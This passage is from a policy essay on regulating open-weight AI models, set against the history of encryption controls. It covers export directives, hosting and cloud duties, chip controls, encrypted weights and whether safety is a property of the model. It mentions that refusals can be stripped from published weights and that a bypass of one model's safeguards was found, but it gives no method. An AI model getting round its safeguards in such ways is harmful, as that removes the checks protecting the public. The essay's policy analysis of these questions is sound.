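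The rule's chances also depend on what it requires. Barthold's argument about editorial choice applies directly to a law that orders developers to filter certain texts or train models to refuse certain requests. It has less force against a law that forbids publishing a model able to break into well-defended computers, because breaking into computers is conduct rather than speech. Restrictions on biological capabilities are harder to classify, since the dangerous output may be a written explanation.

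### Fewer producers, no store of secrets and greater harm

One programmer could write a strong encryption program, as Philip Zimmermann did with PGP, but training a frontier model requires an organisation with enormous amounts of money and computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of leading-edge models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, the successor to a $100 million training run would cost between $1.6 billion and $15 billion four years later. They also report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, puts the American share of the performance of the world's large AI chip clusters at roughly three-quarters and the Chinese share at about 15%.

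Pre-release rules are far easier to enforce than a ban on encryption software would have been, because so few producers make frontier models. But the high cost applies only to making a new frontier model, not to stripping refusals from a published one. Training on a stronger model's answers can also help a competitor catch up more cheaply, as American officials believe Moonshot did.

Refusals and data filtering also need no central store of users' secrets, so one of the best technical objections to escrow does not apply to them. It could apply to a government requirement that cloud companies or chips record what people do with their models.

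The potential harm is greater too, since a model that helped someone start a pandemic could contribute to millions of deaths. This gives governments more reason to act and the public more reason to accept restrictions, but it does not make safeguards harder to remove.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander predicts that governments will ban open weights only after AI-assisted criminals cause serious damage, and thinks it may be safe to wait for that. Alexander reasons that most biological attacks by people outside governments have killed nobody, and that AI would probably make them twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. But Alexander acknowledges that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. Even with a warning, by the time a government reacts, people will have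 downloaded the model that caused the damage, and perhaps several equally capable ones.

### Two readings of the encryption dispute

Coin Center explicitly draws the parallel with Clipper, arguing that criminals and hostile states were never going to choose encryption that the US government could open, and that strong encryption was going to spread anyway. In its view, a rule that restrains defenders but not attackers only weakens the defenders. Hugging Face's experience supports this view of cybersecurity refusals, because GLM-5.2 was available to anyone who wanted to attack or defend a system.

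The analogy is less exact than Coin Center suggests, because Clipper's encryption was not weak against ordinary attackers. Strong encryption was also already public, whereas a dangerous capability found only in unreleased models is not yet available to attackers. A government can still delay the spread of such a capability, at least where developers in other countries haven't matched it. In biology, attackers and defenders with the same model may not be evenly matched, because defenders have to manufacture and distribute medicines.

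In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht expects governments to keep control of AI, although they lost control of encryption. Leicht argues that encryption was too elusive, while AI depends on large data centres, fragile investments and the government's goodwill. Officials could tighten purchasing rules, press companies that host open models, monitor advanced chips and use the best AI systems to watch for competitors. Leicht describes this as likely, not as desirable, and wants outside evaluators and Congress to prevent intelligence agencies from gaining too much power.

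Leicht's argument is persuasive about American laboratories, which need data centres to train and sell their models, but less so about people who already have the weights. Gomes notes that free programs can run compressed models on consumer hardware, and that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A model that now needs a data centre may therefore have an equally capable successor that runs at home. Leicht's argument also depends on either Chinese cooperation or American control over enough of the world's chips to do without it.

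### The June 2026 export directive

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It therefore disabled both models for all customers, including Americans.

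Anthropic said the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found it. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor, known software flaws that other companies' models could also find. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* records that the government revoked the directive on 30 June. Anthropic then restored Fable 5 gradually, while the government cleared Mythos 5 for release to American organisations.

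These steps were possible because every request passed through Anthropic's service. The company could switch the models off, restore them in stages and decide who got access to each. If it had published the weights, the government could have ordered it to stop distributing them, but nobody could have disabled the copies on other people's computers. The report of a bypass would also have mattered much less, since anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards without needing a bypass.

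The directive also showed why customers might want a model that no government can withdraw. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight but called this decision arbitrary because it followed no formal tests or agreed thresholds. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. They recommend open-weight models as one form of insurance but warn that these are politically exposed too. Foreign buyers in the 1990s distrusted encryption that American officials could open, and they now have reason to distrust a service that American officials can switch off. Each use of that power makes published weights more attractive.

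Export law can restrict weights before publication. Publishing weights makes them available in every country, so requiring a licence for each export would in practice end open release of the models it covered. An earlier American rule avoided this by exempting published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the Commerce Department's reasoning that the benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks". The department began withdrawing the rule in May 2025 for other reasons, but the word "currently" allowed for a different judgement about more capable models.

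### Who still has control?

A legal duty works best when it applies to someone who can carry it out. CALEA met this condition because it applied to telephone carriers, which ran the switches. Several kinds of company have comparable control over some part of an open-weight model's lifecycle.

| Who has the duty | What they control | What they could do | What they cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights before release | Test the model, filter its training data or decide not to publish | Copies that people have downloaded |
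| Hosting site | The files it distributes | Remove models known to be dangerous | Private copies and other sites |
| Cloud provider | The computers it rents out | Identify customers and close accounts | Users with their own hardware or a foreign provider |
| Chip maker | Sales and design of new chips | Refuse some sales or build in controls | Older, smuggled and foreign-made chips |

The developer has by far the most control, but only until release. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the law can reach frontier developers because there are so few of them. Ball would regulate the company instead of each model, since models change too often to be a stable legal category. Under this proposal, companies could volunteer for oversight by approved private bodies and receive protection from lawsuits over users' misuse. This suits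 a company that runs a service and can keep improving its safeguards. Ball acknowledges that open-weight developers often can't monitor use or guarantee that safeguards last, and says it is unclear how to solve this problem.

Hosting sites can make dangerous models harder to find, which probably stops some careless users. But the sites cannot easily examine everything they distribute. Gomes reports that Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025. A determined person can also exchange files elsewhere.

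Cloud companies have more influence over the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so most people who want to run it need to rent hardware. A cloud company could check customers' identities, refuse to offer models that fail a safety test and investigate reports of attacks. Truth on the Market argues that companies which provide access are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. This control weakens as smaller models improve. Strict monitoring could also expose innocent customers' confidential work.

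Chip makers can slow the training of new models. Amodei wants the United States to refuse to sell advanced chips to China, because China's domestic production is limited. Such controls are imperfect. Gomes cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in under a year. Export controls also don't stop anyone from running already public weights on chips they own.

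### Encrypted weights and controls in chips

A developer could keep control after distribution by encrypting the weights. This would rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps data hidden even from the computer's owner. A system of this kind could work as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and lets anyone download the encrypted file.
2. The user's processor starts approved software in its protected area. Using a secret key built in by the manufacturer, it signs a statement identifying that software. This is called attestation.
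3. The developer's server checks the statement and sends the decryption key to the protected area.
4. The processor decrypts and runs the model there. The user sees its answers but not its weights.

The approved software could include a filter that the user cannot remove, and the server could withhold the key from a user who broke the rules. But the user could no longer inspect the model, fine-tune it freely or run it on other hardware, and people choose open weights mainly to do these things. The arrangement is closer to a hosted service that runs on the user's computer than to an open-weight release.

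It also brings back a trusted key holder. The developer keeps the decryption key and the manufacturer controls the keys that make attestation believable, so customers depend on both companies and on the governments that regulate them. A stolen decryption key would expose the model instead of users' messages, which is an important improvement on escrow. But someone who extracted the weights from a single processor could publish them, and everyone else could then run the model without the protected hardware.

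Gomes supports hardware controls instead of restrictions on open release. One proposed design, FlexHEG, would add a secure component that makes a chip follow agreed rules. It could record large training runs or limit the chip's computing for work without a valid attestation. Gomes argues that this would let poorer countries keep using open models, whereas restrictions would push people towards unsupervised services and foreign suppliers. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs. Gomes would put the system under an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and accepts that older chips, large-scale attestation and civil liberties pose difficulties.

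A limit on computing is a poor way to stop people from removing a model's refusals, because removing them takes so little training that any limit low enough to prevent it would also block students and small companies. To avoid blocking them, the chip would have to check what the training was for, so either someone would have to approve ordinary projects in advance or the chip would have to report on them. Hardware limits make more sense for detecting very large training runs, which could produce a new frontier model.

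Coin Center opposes any requirement that lawful technology give the government a point of control, and its essay lists open AI and strong encryption as parts of the same dispute. Leicht fears that whoever controls chips and software could use AI to make that control permanent. Gomes replies that access already depends on a few countries and companies, so power is unevenly distributed even without hardware controls. That describes the present fairly, but a compulsory control in every advanced chip would extend this dependence to people who now run models independently.

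### Is safety a property of the model?

In their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption behind most mandated safeguards, that safety is a property of the model. They argue that the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it and how. A bank and a fraudster may ask for almost the same persuasive e-mail, and the model cannot reliably tell the two users apart. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want defences where the harm would occur, such as e-mail filters that catch fraudulent messages.

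The break-in at Hugging Face supports part of this view. Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI for reducing the models' safeguards and failing to isolate the test environment. A company can improve its containment without changing the model, and network owners can fix the flaws that any attacker would use.

But some facts about a model matter in every context. If a model cannot help a novice make a dangerous virus even with good tools, documents and malicious fine-tuning, no user can get that help from it. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss tried to measure this kind of limit. The result may change as tools improve, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a model's weights alone do not determine how safe it is, but the weights still determine much of what an attacker with given tools can do.

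Defences outside the model also take time to work. An e-mail provider can update its filter within hours of a new fraud, but protecting a population from a new virus may take years. For fraud and many cyberattacks, this favours placing duties on the services that attackers have to use. If a model could help cause a pandemic, it favours requiring the developer to pass a test before publishing the weights.
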